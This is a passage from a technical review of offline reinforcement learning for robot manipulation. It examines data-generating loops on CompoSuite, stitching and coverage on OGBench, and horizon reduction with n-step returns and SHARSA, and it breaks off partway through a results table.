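where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the layer derives from the two tokens, and the softmax makes the weights for token i add up to 1. The layer then updates token i with an average of what the tokens contain, weighted by α. Training adjusts how the layer derives q and k, and so determines which parts of a task influence which others. In the modular network from the earlier CompoSuite experiments, the designers fixed this by hand.

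The learned arrangement differs from the hand-built network, where the arm comes last and the other modules get no information from it. When Pham and colleagues looked at attention among the state tokens, every token gave the most weight to the arm, then the goal, the object and finally the obstacle. The obstacle's low rank fits the earlier finding that giving agents the wrong obstacle code did little harm. Pham and colleagues also blanked one encoder's output at a time and measured the change in each decoder's output. Blanking the action barely affected the predicted reward, which is correct, since CompoSuite's reward depends only on the state. All 14 tasks behind these measurements use the IIWA arm, so the arm's importance here comes from its position, not from which arm it is.

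### The self-improvement loop

A generated dataset may look plausible and still be useless for training, so the method tests each one by training a policy on it. One round has five steps:

1. Train the generator on the real recordings and any generated data that has passed the test so far.
2. Generate a million transitions for each target task that has not yet passed.
3. Train policies for each of those tasks on its generated data alone.
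4. Run the policies in the simulator on the task they were meant for.
5. If the success rate exceeds a threshold, add that task's generated data to the generator's training set and stop generating data for it.

The threshold starts at 80%, drops by ten points after any round in which no new task passes, and never goes below 50%.

The policies learn with TD3-BC, an offline RL method that combines a value function with behaviour cloning. Each policy π maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖², where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The Q term favours actions with high estimated value, while the distance term keeps the policy near the action a in the data. The generator produces all the states, actions and rewards in this data. Each policy handles a single task, so all recombination happens in the generator.

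Pham and colleagues expect generated data for one task to help with others. Suppose there are recordings of a Panda with a box, a Jaco with a box and a Panda with a plate. If the generator can produce good data for a Jaco with a plate, the plate encoder learns from a second arm, which should make it more useful for an IIWA with a plate.

Retraining a generator on its own output often makes it worse, a problem called model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression and finds that retraining can avoid collapse if an outside verifier, such as a human or a better model, filters the generated data. In the long run, the estimate moves towards the verifier's knowledge. The simulator plays this role in Pham and colleagues' loop, but it tests the policies trained on a million transitions rather than each transition, so a dataset can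 pass even if many of its transitions are physically impossible. The separate encoders give some further protection, since bad plate data can't alter the dumbbell encoder, but bad data can still affect the transformer layers, which all tasks share.

### Fourteen recorded tasks out of 64

For the main experiments, Pham and colleagues used only the 64 tasks with the IIWA arm. They gave the generator expert recordings for 14 of these tasks, ran the loop on the other 50, and evaluated 32 of those 50.

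The 14 tasks include every object, obstacle and objective, so the 32 test tasks are all unseen compositions. Half of the 14 use the box, though, while the dumbbell and the hollow box appear in two each. Leaving out the arm, which never changes, there are 48 possible pairs of elements, and the training tasks contain 31 of them. Each test task has three such pairs:

| Pairs that occur in the 14 training tasks | Test tasks |
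|---|---|
| All three | 5 |
| Two | 14 |
| One | 10 |
| None | 3 |

So 27 of the 32 test tasks contain at least one new pair, while test tasks in CompoSuite's uniform split almost never do. Holding the arm fixed makes the problem easier in another way, because the arm is one of the elements offline agents transferred worst.

### Results after four rounds

After four rounds, policies trained on the generated data averaged 55% success on the 32 test tasks, up 22 points from about 33% before the first retraining.

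Pham and colleagues also trained policies directly on the 14 recorded tasks, with no generated data. They used TD3-BC with two networks of similar size, the hand-built modular network and a small transformer with one encoder per element. The transformer succeeded about twice as often as the modular network. It also did slightly better than the generator's policies before the first retraining, so generating data alone was no improvement on training a policy with the same kind of encoders. After one round of the loop, the generator's policies did better than the transformer. None of these comparisons includes a BC agent, which may matter because BC beat IQL on CompoSuite's expert recordings.

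Pham and colleagues also track coverage, counting a task as covered if it has real recordings or its generated data has passed the test. Coverage rose from about 20% of the 64 tasks to nearly 55%, or about 35 tasks, so generated data had passed for roughly 21 of the 50 tasks without recordings. By the end, the threshold had fallen to 70%.

The gains were largest on tasks where the policies had succeeded at least occasionally from the start. The few tasks with no early success improved more slowly. Pham and colleagues see this as evidence that the encoders improve with each round. Repetition could also contribute, because each round draws new data and trains new policies. The 55% figure uses the best result so far for each task, so it would tend to rise even if the generator never changed. The average for each round also rises, but a task that has passed keeps its passing score in later rounds.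 Running the loop without retraining the generator would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

The 55% is probably also too high because Pham and colleagues test each policy ten times during training, with ten attempts each time, and keep the best. A policy with a true success rate of 50% at every test would average about 74% on its best one. If they average five policies before picking the best test, as their description may mean, the figure would be about 61%. The paper doesn't mention retesting the selected policy. This bias affects all the generators, so it matters less for comparisons between them.

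### Transformer or element-specific encoders

Pham and colleagues ran the loop with three other generators to test whether the main one succeeds because it is a transformer or because of how it divides up a transition. The direct comparison between policies can't separate these explanations. The simplest alternative is an ordinary feed-forward network based on Lu and colleagues' design, with about as many weights as the main model (26 million).

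| Generator | How it reads a transition | Gain over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | All 164 numbers at once | 17 points |
| Standard transformer | Arbitrary blocks of about 15 numbers, one shared encoder | 15 points |
| Transformer with one encoder per axis | Arm, object and so on; all objects share an encoder | 16 points |
| Transformer with one encoder per element | Arm, object and so on; each object has its own encoder | 22 points |

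Before retraining, the standard transformer had the lowest success rate, below even the feed-forward network, although it has as many tokens as the best model. Attention alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Cutting the list into meaningful pieces helped a lot. The two generators that did this started well ahead of the other two, and only they eventually beat the transformer policy trained directly on the recordings.

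Giving each element its own encoder also helped, but by a smaller amount. The model with separate encoders gained six points more than the one with a single encoder per axis and finished ahead of it, though the size of that advantage is uncertain with three training runs per generator. Separate encoders may help because the same position requires a different grasp depending on the object.

These results support the architecture explanation more directly than the earlier CompoSuite experiments did, because all four generators learned from the same 14 tasks. But the designers chose the parts in advance, using a state that lists the arm, object, obstacle and goal separately, so the model learns only how those parts interact.

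The best generator takes 2.4 hours to produce a million transitions for a task on one workstation GPU, while the feed-forward network takes 14 minutes.

### Fifty-six recorded tasks out of 256

The main experiments do not show whether the method works when the arm also varies. To choose how much data to use, Pham and colleagues first trained the feed-forward generator, without the loop, on between 56 and 224 of CompoSuite's 256 tasks. They then compared policies trained on its data with policies trained on real data. With more than 182 tasks, the policies trained on generated data earned on average less than 15% less total reward. The gap grew sharply at 56 tasks, where the generator no longer produced useful data for most unseen compositions. CompoSuite's online agents showed a similar drop.

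They then ran the loop with 56 recorded tasks, comparing the feed-forward generator with the one that has element-specific encoders. The generator with element-specific encoders again produced better policies in every round and succeeded at least once on more tasks. Its threshold stayed at 80%, while the feed-forward generator's fell to 70%. However, the gap was somewhat smaller than in the IIWA experiments, and the average for each round improved only slightly for both.

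Pham and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the larger number of recorded tasks, since 56 of 256 is the same proportion as 14 of 64. Pair coverage is consistent with this explanation. A random set of 56 tasks leaves out very few pairs, so the feed-forward generator encounters fewer new ones than in the IIWA experiments. The larger test doesn't include the two intermediate transformers, so the evidence that separates the effect of attention from that of the encoders comes only from tasks on a single arm, the IIWA. It also doesn't cover the restricted split, where the rare element's encoder would have only one task to learn from.

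### What "nearly all held-out tasks" means

The paper's abstract describes the method as "ultimately solving nearly all held-out tasks". This counts a task as solved if any policy succeeds on it at least once. Each task has five policies, and each policy gets ten tests of ten attempts, for a total of 500 attempts in a single round. If the count includes all of them and the attempts are independent, policies that succeed 1% of the time would have a 99% chance of solving the task by this measure. The 55% average and the roughly 21 of 50 tasks that passed the threshold are much better measures of performance.

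Rare successes can still be useful if the robot is allowed to practise. Pham and colleagues took the two test tasks with the lowest non-zero success rates in one run, 8% and 12%, both involving the dumbbell. They gave the generated data for each to RLPD, an RL method that combines existing data with its own practice. RLPD reached 80% to 100% success within 500,000 decisions, while an agent that practised from scratch had no success after five million. This is good evidence that the generated data was useful for learning, but it covers only two tasks, and the resulting agent is no longer offline.

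### Testing on the target tasks

Step 4 of the loop runs policies in the simulator on the tasks that the experiment later scores. The policies don't learn from these attempts, and the generator doesn't learn from them directly. But the results determine which policy to keep and which generated data to train on next, so the loop is not purely offline.

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes zero-shot offline RL, in which a developer trains one policy and deploys it without further adaptation, from a setting in which the developer trains several policies and picks one after trial runs in the target environment. Many offline RL papers use the second setting without acknowledging it. The first round of Pham and colleagues' method falls into this second setting. Later rounds use trial runs more heavily, because the results also shape the training data.

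The zero-shot claim holds only in a narrower sense. Training never includes real recordings of a target task, and the generator doesn't train on its own data for a task until that task has passed. About a third of attempts succeed before the generator receives any feedback. That is the fairer measure of what it can learn from 14 recorded tasks, though choosing the best of several tests still inflates it. The 55% figure reflects the same recordings plus repeated access to a simulator of the target tasks.

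Pham and colleagues could have run the loop on only the 18 unrecorded tasks they didn't score, then tested once on the other 32. A rise in success on those 32 would show that the generator had become better at new combinations, as the paper argues.

Pham and colleagues count ten simulator attempts per task per round, or 20,000 decisions per task over four rounds. They compare this with RLPD, which started from the recordings of the 14 tasks, practised for 100,000 decisions on each target task and almost never succeeded. But their training settings, with five policies and ten tests of each, imply 250,000 decisions per task per round, or a million over four rounds for a task that never passes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the loop needs less interaction than RLPD, though it does show that RLPD couldn't use recordings from other tasks in the practice it had.

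Even the lower count would mean 500 attempts on a physical robot in the first round for 50 tasks, many of them with policies that fail. The paper includes no experiments on real robots or with camera images. Pham and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator test with a score that needs no interaction, but they haven't tried one.

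## OGBench: reaching new arrangements from undirected data

Park and colleagues built OGBench's manipulation data by having scripts move objects around at random, and they recorded no rewards. In CompoSuite, by contrast, every recording comes from an attempt at a named task, and the agent receives a code specifying its task. An OGBench agent gets no such code and has to learn from the random recordings how to get from any state to any other. At test time it faces new pairings of start and goal, some of them hundreds of decisions apart, so either long horizons or thin coverage could explain a failure.

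### Cubes, scenes and puzzles

OGBench also contains mazes and a drawing game, but its manipulation tasks all use one simulated arm, the six-jointed UR5e with a two-finger gripper. An action is five numbers: a small movement of the gripper in each of three directions, a small turn, and a change in how far the gripper is open. The agent sees either exact positions, as a list of 28 to 115 numbers, or a 64-by-64-pixel camera image in which the arm is transparent. The scores below are for exact positions unless noted.

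In the cube tasks, one to four cubes lie on a table. To generate the training data, a script repeatedly picks a random cube and sets it down in a random place or on top of another cube. At test time, the robot must move cubes to new places, or stack, swap or permute them. To swap two cubes, it must first move one of them out of the way, a step the goal doesn't specify.

The scene tasks have a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons. One button locks and unlocks the drawer, and the other does the same for the window. The script again interacts with these objects at random. One goal requires the robot to unlock the drawer, open it, put the cube inside and close it. The longest goal takes eight such steps.

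The puzzle tasks are a physical version of the game Lights Out. Pressing a button in a grid flips its colour and the colours of the buttons directly above, below and beside it. The script presses buttons at random, and the goal is a pattern of colours. The order of the presses doesn't matter and pressing the same button again undoes the first press, so a solution is a set of buttons to press once each. The largest grid, 4 × 6, has 2²⁴ patterns, or about 16.8 million.

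The Kitchen task in D4RL, a 2020 collection of offline RL datasets, is an earlier test of this type. It requires stitching and chains up to four steps over about 250 decisions, but it tests agents on a single fixed goal. In OGBench, Park and colleagues use five goals per task, with 50 attempts at each goal at three points late in training. With eight seeds, each score is based on 6,000 attempts, compared with 96 for CompoSuite's scores on unseen tasks in the uniform split.

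Testing on several goals instead of one can change which method looks best. In a large maze that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross, goal-conditioned IQL scored 64% and quasimetric RL 37% on D4RL's single goal. On OGBench's five goals, goal-conditioned IQL scored 34% and quasimetric RL 75%. The two versions also use different recordings, so the extra goals may not be the whole reason for the reversal.

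### Why copying should fail

Goal-conditioned BC trains a policy π(a | s, g), which outputs an action a for the current state s and a goal g. The recordings contain no goals, so training takes a state and an action from a recording, uses a later state from the same recording as the goal, and treats the action as the right one for reaching it. This is a reasonable guess because the robot did eventually reach that state.

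Suppose a red cube and a blue cube both start on the left of a table, in arrangement A. One recording starts at A and ends at B, where the red cube has moved to the right. Another starts at B and ends at C, where both cubes are on the right. At test time, the robot starts at A and has to reach C. The training data includes A as a start and C as a goal, but never the two together. This is an unseen composition much like an IIWA arm with a plate, except that the two axes are now the start and the goal.

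Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, turned this into a general argument. Suppose that several policies, each with its own habits, made the recordings. Cloning all the recordings without any goals always gives one blended policy that visits every state as often as the whole group does. In the example, the blended policy moves the red cube and, once at B, can carry on to C, so it connects A to C although none of the original policies does. Goal-conditioned BC trains on the pairs that the individual policies connect, while a useful agent should handle the pairs that the blended policy connects. They proved, with a five-state example, that these two sets of pairs can differ. The difference depends on which policies made the recordings, so even infinite data from the same policies would not remove it.

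The proof shows that cloning has no guarantee on the missing pairs, not that it must fail on them, so Ghugare and colleagues also ran experiments. They found that D4RL's mazes were a poor test because most of the test pairs already occurred within single recordings. This may explain why earlier researchers reported good results for cloning on tasks that were supposed to need stitching. They then made new recordings in which each policy kept to its own region of a maze, and tested agents on routes between regions. Two cloning methods did badly, and for one of them, a transformer, ten times as much data barely helped and extra layers made no difference. They also built a small game in which each of two recording policies collected one key and the agent had to collect both. None of these experiments used a robot arm.

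### How value learning gets through the middle state

Goal-conditioned IQL can solve the example because it learns how far each state is from the goal. Its reward is −1 for every step before the goal and 0 on arrival, so the value V(s, g) is minus the number of steps from s to g, ignoring the discount. Suppose each of the two recordings lasts 100 steps. Training on the second recording gives V(B, C) = −100. If training also labels the first recording with the goal C, the last step before B gets the target −1 + V(B, C) = −101, the step before that gets −102, and so on back to V(A, C) = −200. This is the correct value even though no recording goes from A to C. Moving the red cube to the right raises the value for goal C, so a policy that seeks high values favors that move.

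The calculation depends on using C as a goal for a recording that never reaches it. OGBench does this by drawing 30% of the goals for value learning from anywhere in the data. Another 50% are later states of the same recording, and 20% are the current state.

The calculation also assumes that both recordings pass through exactly the same B, which almost never happens when a state is a list of 37 decimal numbers. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant walking on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path rarely does. When paths rarely cross, value passes from one recording to another only if the network assigns similar values to similar states. Value learning therefore still relies on the network to generalise, though only between similar states and not to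 a wholly unfamiliar pair.

### Stitching without value learning

Methods that learn values from their own estimates can be unstable on fixed data, so some researchers have tried to add stitching to BC instead. Ghugare and colleagues did this by changing the goals of training examples. If an example heads from A to B, their method picks a state close to B in another recording and uses a later state from that recording as the new goal. In the cube example, "from A, do this to reach B" becomes "from A, do this to reach C". The change improved one of the cloning methods on five of six maze tasks and raised success by a factor of up to 2.5 across the experiments.

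The method needs a good measure of how close two states are. In a maze, the distance between two positions works well. With cubes, two states can look close because the arm is in the same pose, even though a cube is in the wrong place.

In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) left the goals unchanged but changed how the network encodes them. The network turns each state into a list of numbers, called its representation. An extra training loss makes it use the current state's representation to predict that of a state some random number of steps later. States along the same route then tend to get similar representations. If C's representation is close to B's, an agent at A given the goal C should start out as if heading for B, which is the right way to begin.

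Adding the extra loss to goal-conditioned BC raised average success over eight OGBench tasks from 26% to 35%. A version that predicted only one step ahead scored 26%, so the gain seems to come from predicting further into the future. Lawson and colleagues tried four weights for the loss in each environment and reported the best, so tuning probably accounts for some of the nine points. Seven of the eight tasks involve moving a robot around a maze or dribbling a ball. In a simulated humanoid maze task, success rose from 29% to 51%.

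The only manipulation task is the scene task with camera images, where the method scored 17%, plain goal-conditioned BC scored 12%, and a variant of goal-conditioned IQL that learns only V scored 25%. So the extra loss helps cloning stitch in mazes, but there is little evidence yet that it does so for manipulation.

### The 2024 baselines

Park and colleagues tuned and ran six methods on every task. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of them. Contrastive RL estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is to reach a goal, then improves on that behaviour once. Hierarchical IQL (HIQL) learns values as IQL does but uses two policies, one to choose a subgoal ten steps ahead and the other to choose actions to reach it.

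| Task | Recorded transitions | Goal-conditioned BC | Contrastive RL | HIQL | Goal-conditioned IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 1 million | 6 | 19 | 15 | 68 |
| Two cubes | 1 million | 1 | 10 | 6 | 40 |
| Three cubes | 3 million | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Four cubes | 5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene | 1 million | 5 | 19 | 38 | 51 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 1 million | 2 | 3 | 12 | 95 |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 7 | 26 |
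| 4 × 5 puzzle | 3 million | 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 × 6 puzzle | 5 million | 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Later methods have raised some of these scores. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), several methods, including IQL, reach 98% or 99% on one of the five one-cube goals.

Goal-conditioned BC never gets above 6%. Missing pairs could explain the low scores with several cubes, but not the one-cube score. Moving a single cube to a new place requires no stitching, because it takes one pick-and-place and the recordings contain thousands of them.

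The 3 × 3 puzzle supports the same conclusion. The longest goal on the largest grid takes 24 presses and about 800 decisions, or roughly 33 decisions per press. At that pace, a 1,000-step recording would contain about 30 presses and more than 400 pairs of an earlier and a later pattern. The 1,000 recordings would then contain over 400,000 such pairs, while a 3 × 3 grid allows only 512 × 512 = 262,144 different ones. Most pairs of start and goal therefore probably occur in at least one recording, yet goal-conditioned BC succeeds 2% of the time.

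The aimlessness of the recordings probably explains this better. If the script reached a pattern after 15 random presses, the first press belongs to the correct set of buttons only about half the time, no better than a random choice. Copying it teaches the policy almost nothing about the goal. The same applies when the script put a cube down in several other places before reaching the position later labeled as the goal in training. OGBench's low BC scores thus reflect both missing pairs and poor examples. Ghugare and colleagues tested the effect of missing pairs more cleanly, because their recording policies moved toward definite goals.

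Goal-conditioned IQL does much better with aimless recordings because it can learn that a press moved the pattern further from the goal. Its lead over contrastive RL on most of these tasks also suggests that being able to look for better behaviour than the recordings contain helps in manipulation. In the mazes, contrastive RL usually did better, and Park and colleagues leave the reason open.

How a method turns values into actions may matter too. In CompoSuite, IQL cloned the recorded actions, giving more weight to the good ones. HIQL does something similar at both of its levels. OGBench's goal-conditioned IQL instead trains its policy much as TD3-BC does, with a Q term and a cloning term. On the 3 × 3 puzzle, HIQL scored 12% and goal-conditioned IQL scored 95% from the same recordings.

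### More cubes and more buttons

The fall from 68% to 0% as cubes are added is hard to interpret. A four-cube task has more possible arrangements, a longer horizon and a larger state than a one-cube task, and the fivefold increase in data is small next to the growth in arrangements. The puzzles allow a sharper comparison:

| Puzzle | Patterns | Most presses any goal needs | Goal-conditioned IQL |
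|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 9 | 95% |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 7 | 26% |
| 4 × 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 14% |
| 4 × 6 | 16,777,216 | 24 | 12% |

Success drops by 69 points between the 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids, even though the hardest 4 × 4 goal takes fewer presses, so a longer horizon can't easily explain the difference. Thin coverage is the better explanation for this particular drop. The number of patterns grows 128-fold while the amount of data stays the same. Only 4,096 of the 4 × 4 patterns are reachable from any one start, but there are still about 268 million possible pairs of a start and a reachable goal. By the same estimate as before, the recordings contain fewer than one in 500 of them.

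The two largest grids are less informative. On a second set of recordings with more random noise, goal-conditioned IQL scored 19% on the 4 × 5 grid, with almost no variation between seeds. An agent that always reached one of the five goals and never the others would score 20%, so the average may reflect one easy goal more than skill at the puzzle.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the cube tasks, in which agents carried boxes around a small grid with no robot arm and only six possible actions. In training, the boxes had to go from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter. In testing, they had to go to the diagonally opposite quarter, which requires two of the familiar moves in a row. An agent that learned values step by step, as IQL does, was nearly perfect with one box and scored 0% with four.

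The agent often failed by carrying one box towards the diagonal quarter while the others were still in their starting quarter, which spread the boxes out in a way that never occurred in training. In the two-cube example, a robot that moves the blue cube first makes the same kind of mistake. The cube is in the right place, but no recording shows what to do next.

These agents practised during training, so the result carries over to offline agents only indirectly. An offline agent would presumably do worse, because it cannot discover such states by accident. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also tested a setting in which agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. The correct route in that setting stays among familiar states. Agents that learned values only from the rewards that followed, without passing estimates back step by step, mostly did well too,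 and larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and testing for both kinds of agent. This qualifies the finding by Ghugare and colleagues that larger networks don't help. Their experiment enlarged a cloning policy trained on fixed data, whereas this one enlarged a value network trained on 500 million transitions from the agent's own practice.

HIQL's scores also depend on the form of the input. With one cube, it scores 15% when given exact positions and 89% when given camera images. The same change raises its score from 0% to 14% on four cubes and from 12% to 73% on the 3 × 3 puzzle. The same kind of script made both sets of recordings, and the images contain no extra information about the task. Park and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how HIQL learns to represent its subgoals, because only the image version uses an additional training signal for them. Whatever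 the cause, a low score on these tasks can come from a poor representation even when the recordings contain enough to succeed.

### Noise in the recorded actions

Park and colleagues generated their recordings with scripts, which they publish, so they could change one property of the data and run everything again. On the one-cube task and the 3 × 3 puzzle, they varied the strength of the random noise that the script adds to each action. Success on the one-cube task was 99% with a suitable amount of noise and 6% with none.

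A script without noise takes only one action in any given state, so the value function has nothing to compare that action with. The recordings also contain no examples of correcting a small error, because the arm goes straight to the cube and places it neatly. Noisy recordings contain both alternative actions and corrections, so they can be more useful for training even though they look worse by the usual standards. This agrees with the finding by Simchowitz and colleagues that cloning is safer when demonstrations cover the states widely.

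The settings Park and colleagues chose after tuning fit this explanation. For goal-conditioned IQL, the weight on staying close to the recorded actions was 1.0 for the ordinary manipulation recordings and 0.03 for the noisier ones, so the policy could safely depart further from the noisy data. A heavier weight might also have made the drop to 6% smaller.

Park and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that people who collect robot data may need to put coverage well ahead of quality. OGBench's noisier recordings raised goal-conditioned IQL from 68% to 99% on one cube, but lowered it from 40% to 23% on two cubes and from 51% to 26% on the scene. The script for the noisier recordings also reacts to the current state, while the ordinary script follows a plan fixed in advance. Still, the results show that more noise can hurt on tasks with several steps.

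Noise also provides a different kind of coverage from what CompoSuite measures. It adds states near the script's existing paths but does not deliberately add new cube arrangements or start-goal pairs. An agent trained with too little of this coverage fails at basic control, and on a task with a new arrangement, that failure would look like an inability to recombine.

### Goals from the same recording

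Goal-conditioned IQL can use different goals to train its value functions and its policy. The value functions train partly on random goals, which they need in order to learn distances that span recordings. Park and colleagues were puzzled to find that the policy usually did better when trained only on goals from later in the same recording, even for the scene and puzzle tasks, which should need stitching. In the example, the value function learns the distance from A to C, but the policy never trains on that pair and has to extrapolate at test time. Park and colleagues call it unsatisfying that success depends on the "seemingly 'magical'" generalisation of neural networks.

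Part of the answer may be that random goals do harm. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out that a randomly drawn goal is often unreachable from the state it is paired with, and that training on many such pairs can be worse than using no random goals. Nearly every arrangement of cubes on a table is reachable, but there is a related problem because the cloning term pulls the policy towards the recorded action whatever the goal is. If the script was carrying the red cube to the left and the random goal has it on the right, that term teaches the policy to ignore the goal. When the goal comes from the same recording, the robot did at least reach it after taking the recorded action.

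The length of the recordings may also be part of the explanation. The longest cube goals take about 400 decisions for up to four cubes, or roughly 100 per cube, so a recording of 1,000 decisions has room for about ten cube moves. A later state in the same recording will often differ from the current one in the position of several cubes. By the same estimate, a scene recording has room for about 20 task steps. The policy's training pairs therefore include many sequences as long as those in the test, even though the exact arrangements are new. This makes the policy's generalisation easier to explain, and it also means that these tasks test stitching less strictly than the argument about A, B and C suggests.

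OGBench's maze settings are consistent with this. Some maze datasets contain only trips of at most four cells, while the test routes are much longer. On these datasets, half of the policy's training goals are random and half come from the same recording. On the datasets where the robot wanders in random directions, all of the policy's goals are random. The chosen settings thus include random goals where single recordings are too short or too aimless to contain journeys like those in the test.

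*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) keeps the same division. It uses OGBench's proportions of random and same-recording goals for its value function, and takes the policy's goals only from the same recording. Since the scripts are public, it would be easy to test whether same-recording goals are sufficient because the recordings are long. The test would cut the cube recordings into pieces that each contain one move, and train the policy on both kinds of goal. If recording length is the reason, the advantage of same-recording goals should disappear.

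## OGBench with up to a billion transitions: missing combinations or long horizons?

After OGBench's first results, limited data coverage and long horizons were both possible explanations for the failures on tasks with many cubes and large puzzles. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by adding data. They used OGBench's scripts to generate a billion transitions for each task, about a thousand times the usual amount. If agents fail because the data covers too little, their scores should rise as the dataset grows.

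### The tasks and the controls

The manipulation tasks are the 4 × 5 and 4 × 6 button puzzles and a new task with eight cubes, twice as many as in OGBench's hardest cube task. In a fourth task, a simulated humanoid crosses a large maze. Park and colleagues trained agents on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions for each task. The largest manipulation datasets contain about a million recordings and ten million single moves, on the scale of the largest collections of real robot data.

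Agents could fail on such tasks for many other reasons, so Park and colleagues removed the ones they could. The agents receive exact positions instead of images. Their goals specify only what matters, such as where the cubes should end up, and not the arm's pose. Park and colleagues also dropped test goals that might require generalising beyond the recordings, though the only one they name is swapping two cubes, in a smaller task used as a check.

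As a check, the same methods were trained on recordings from the same scripts, but with two cubes and with the 4 × 4 puzzle. Success generally rose with more data. Random play of this kind can therefore teach an agent to grasp, place and press well enough to reach goals, and the methods' code evidently works.

### Where the standard methods stop

Park and colleagues tested four standard methods. Flow BC is behavioural cloning that samples from a learned distribution of actions. IQL and contrastive RL were used in OGBench's first experiments, and SAC+BC is a close relative of TD3-BC. Each score averages 900 attempts.

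All four methods scored 0% on eight cubes at every data size. None scored above 20% on either puzzle, and more data barely changed the best result. IQL scored 20% on the 4 × 5 puzzle with 10 million transitions and 19% with a billion. With a billion, it solved the first of the five goals 97% of the time and never solved the other four. This supports the suspicion that the steady 19% in the original OGBench results on the same puzzle came from one easy goal.

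Park and colleagues then tried to improve SAC+BC's results on the billion-transition data. They enlarged its network 35-fold to 591 million weights, which took eight days to train. They also tried transformers, more flexible policies, bigger batches, lower learning rates and training for five times as long. Some changes helped in the humanoid maze, and transformers and larger networks helped on some tasks, but none came close to solving all of them. They acknowledge that a still larger network with a lower learning rate might do better, but they lacked the resources to try it.

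### How value errors accumulate

IQL and SAC+BC train the value of each state on their own estimate for the next one, which researchers call bootstrapping.

Suppose a goal is 500 decisions away. One decision before the goal, the target depends almost entirely on the reward, so the estimate is accurate. Two decisions before it, the estimate includes the first one's error plus a fitting error of its own. The estimate for the starting state comes after about 500 such steps, so if each step adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total is 50. The errors often do share a direction, because a method that prefers the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high.

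An error of 50 is serious because being one decision closer to the goal changes the value by only about 1. The policy would still pick the right action if the error were the same for every action, but training doesn't guarantee this. Cloning has no such chain because its targets are recorded actions, which stay fixed.

To see whether this happens when no data is missing, Park and colleagues built a toy task called combination-lock. It has H states in a fixed random order, and in each state one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the beginning. The agent receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches the last state. They varied H from 256 to 4,096 and compared two versions of Q-learning, one with the ordinary one-step target and one that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using a value estimate. The one-step learner's data covered all 2H state-action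 pairs evenly.

The one-step learner's success fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both learners matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true number of remaining steps, and its error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates did little to help. A wrong action adds one extra step in the first state but almost H near the end, so the agent has the least room for error in its values at the start, where the accumulated error is largest.

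The comparison favours the 64-step learner in one respect. Its recordings contain either 64 correct actions in a row or 64 wrong ones, so a wrong first action appears to lose 64 steps instead of 1. That makes the right action easier to pick and may account for some of the difference in success, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference in value errors.

### Longer returns and nearer subgoals

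The 64-step target is an example of an n-step return:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₜ₊ₙ, a′).

Here a′ is the action the agent itself would choose n steps later. The longer return shortens the chain of estimates by a factor of n. Park and colleagues used n = 25 for the puzzles and n = 50 for the cubes, so a puzzle goal 800 decisions away involves about 32 estimates instead of 800.

But the target includes n recorded actions, whether or not they were good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) points out that this makes it unclear which policy the values describe. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) gives an example on a 4 × 4 grid. One recording begins with a good move and later runs into a penalty. A three-step return counts the penalty against the good move, so the agent avoids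 it, although the best route makes that move and then switches to the other recording. Long returns can therefore make it harder to stitch recordings together.

OGBench's scripts probably reduce this problem because a button press takes roughly 33 decisions and a cube move about 100, so 25 or 50 recorded decisions usually fall within a single purposeful movement.

Long horizons also make the policy harder to learn. Even with perfect values, it must learn which small motor command suits each combination of current state and distant goal. A hierarchical policy like HIQL's splits this into two easier tasks, in which a high-level policy picks a subgoal n decisions ahead and a low-level policy picks the actions to reach it. Hierarchical flow BC trains both policies by behavioral cloning alone.

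SHARSA, Park and colleagues' own method, shortens both horizons. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. The high-level policy, which has learned to imitate the recordings, proposes 32 possible subgoals.
2. A value function scores each subgoal by how well it leads to the final goal, and SHARSA keeps the best.
3. The low-level policy, another clone, picks an action that leads towards that subgoal.

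The value function learns from n-step returns and estimates how well the recorded behaviour does from each subgoal. Its training rule, SARSA, never searches for the best action, which avoids repeatedly picking overestimates. The agent improves on the recorded behaviour only by choosing among the 32 proposals. Alternatives that gradually adjusted a subgoal towards higher value did worse, especially on the puzzles, where a button has one of two colours and nothing in between.

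### Scores at each data size

The table gives final success rates in per cent, averaged over five goals.

| Task | Transitions | IQL | SAC+BC | n-step SAC+BC | Hierarchical flow BC | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 puzzle | 1 million | 8 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 million | 20 | 19 | 40 | 3 | 95 |
| | 100 million | 20 | 19 | 71 | 6 | 96 |
| | 1 billion | 19 | 16 | 71 | 5 | 96 |
| 4 × 6 puzzle | 1 million | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
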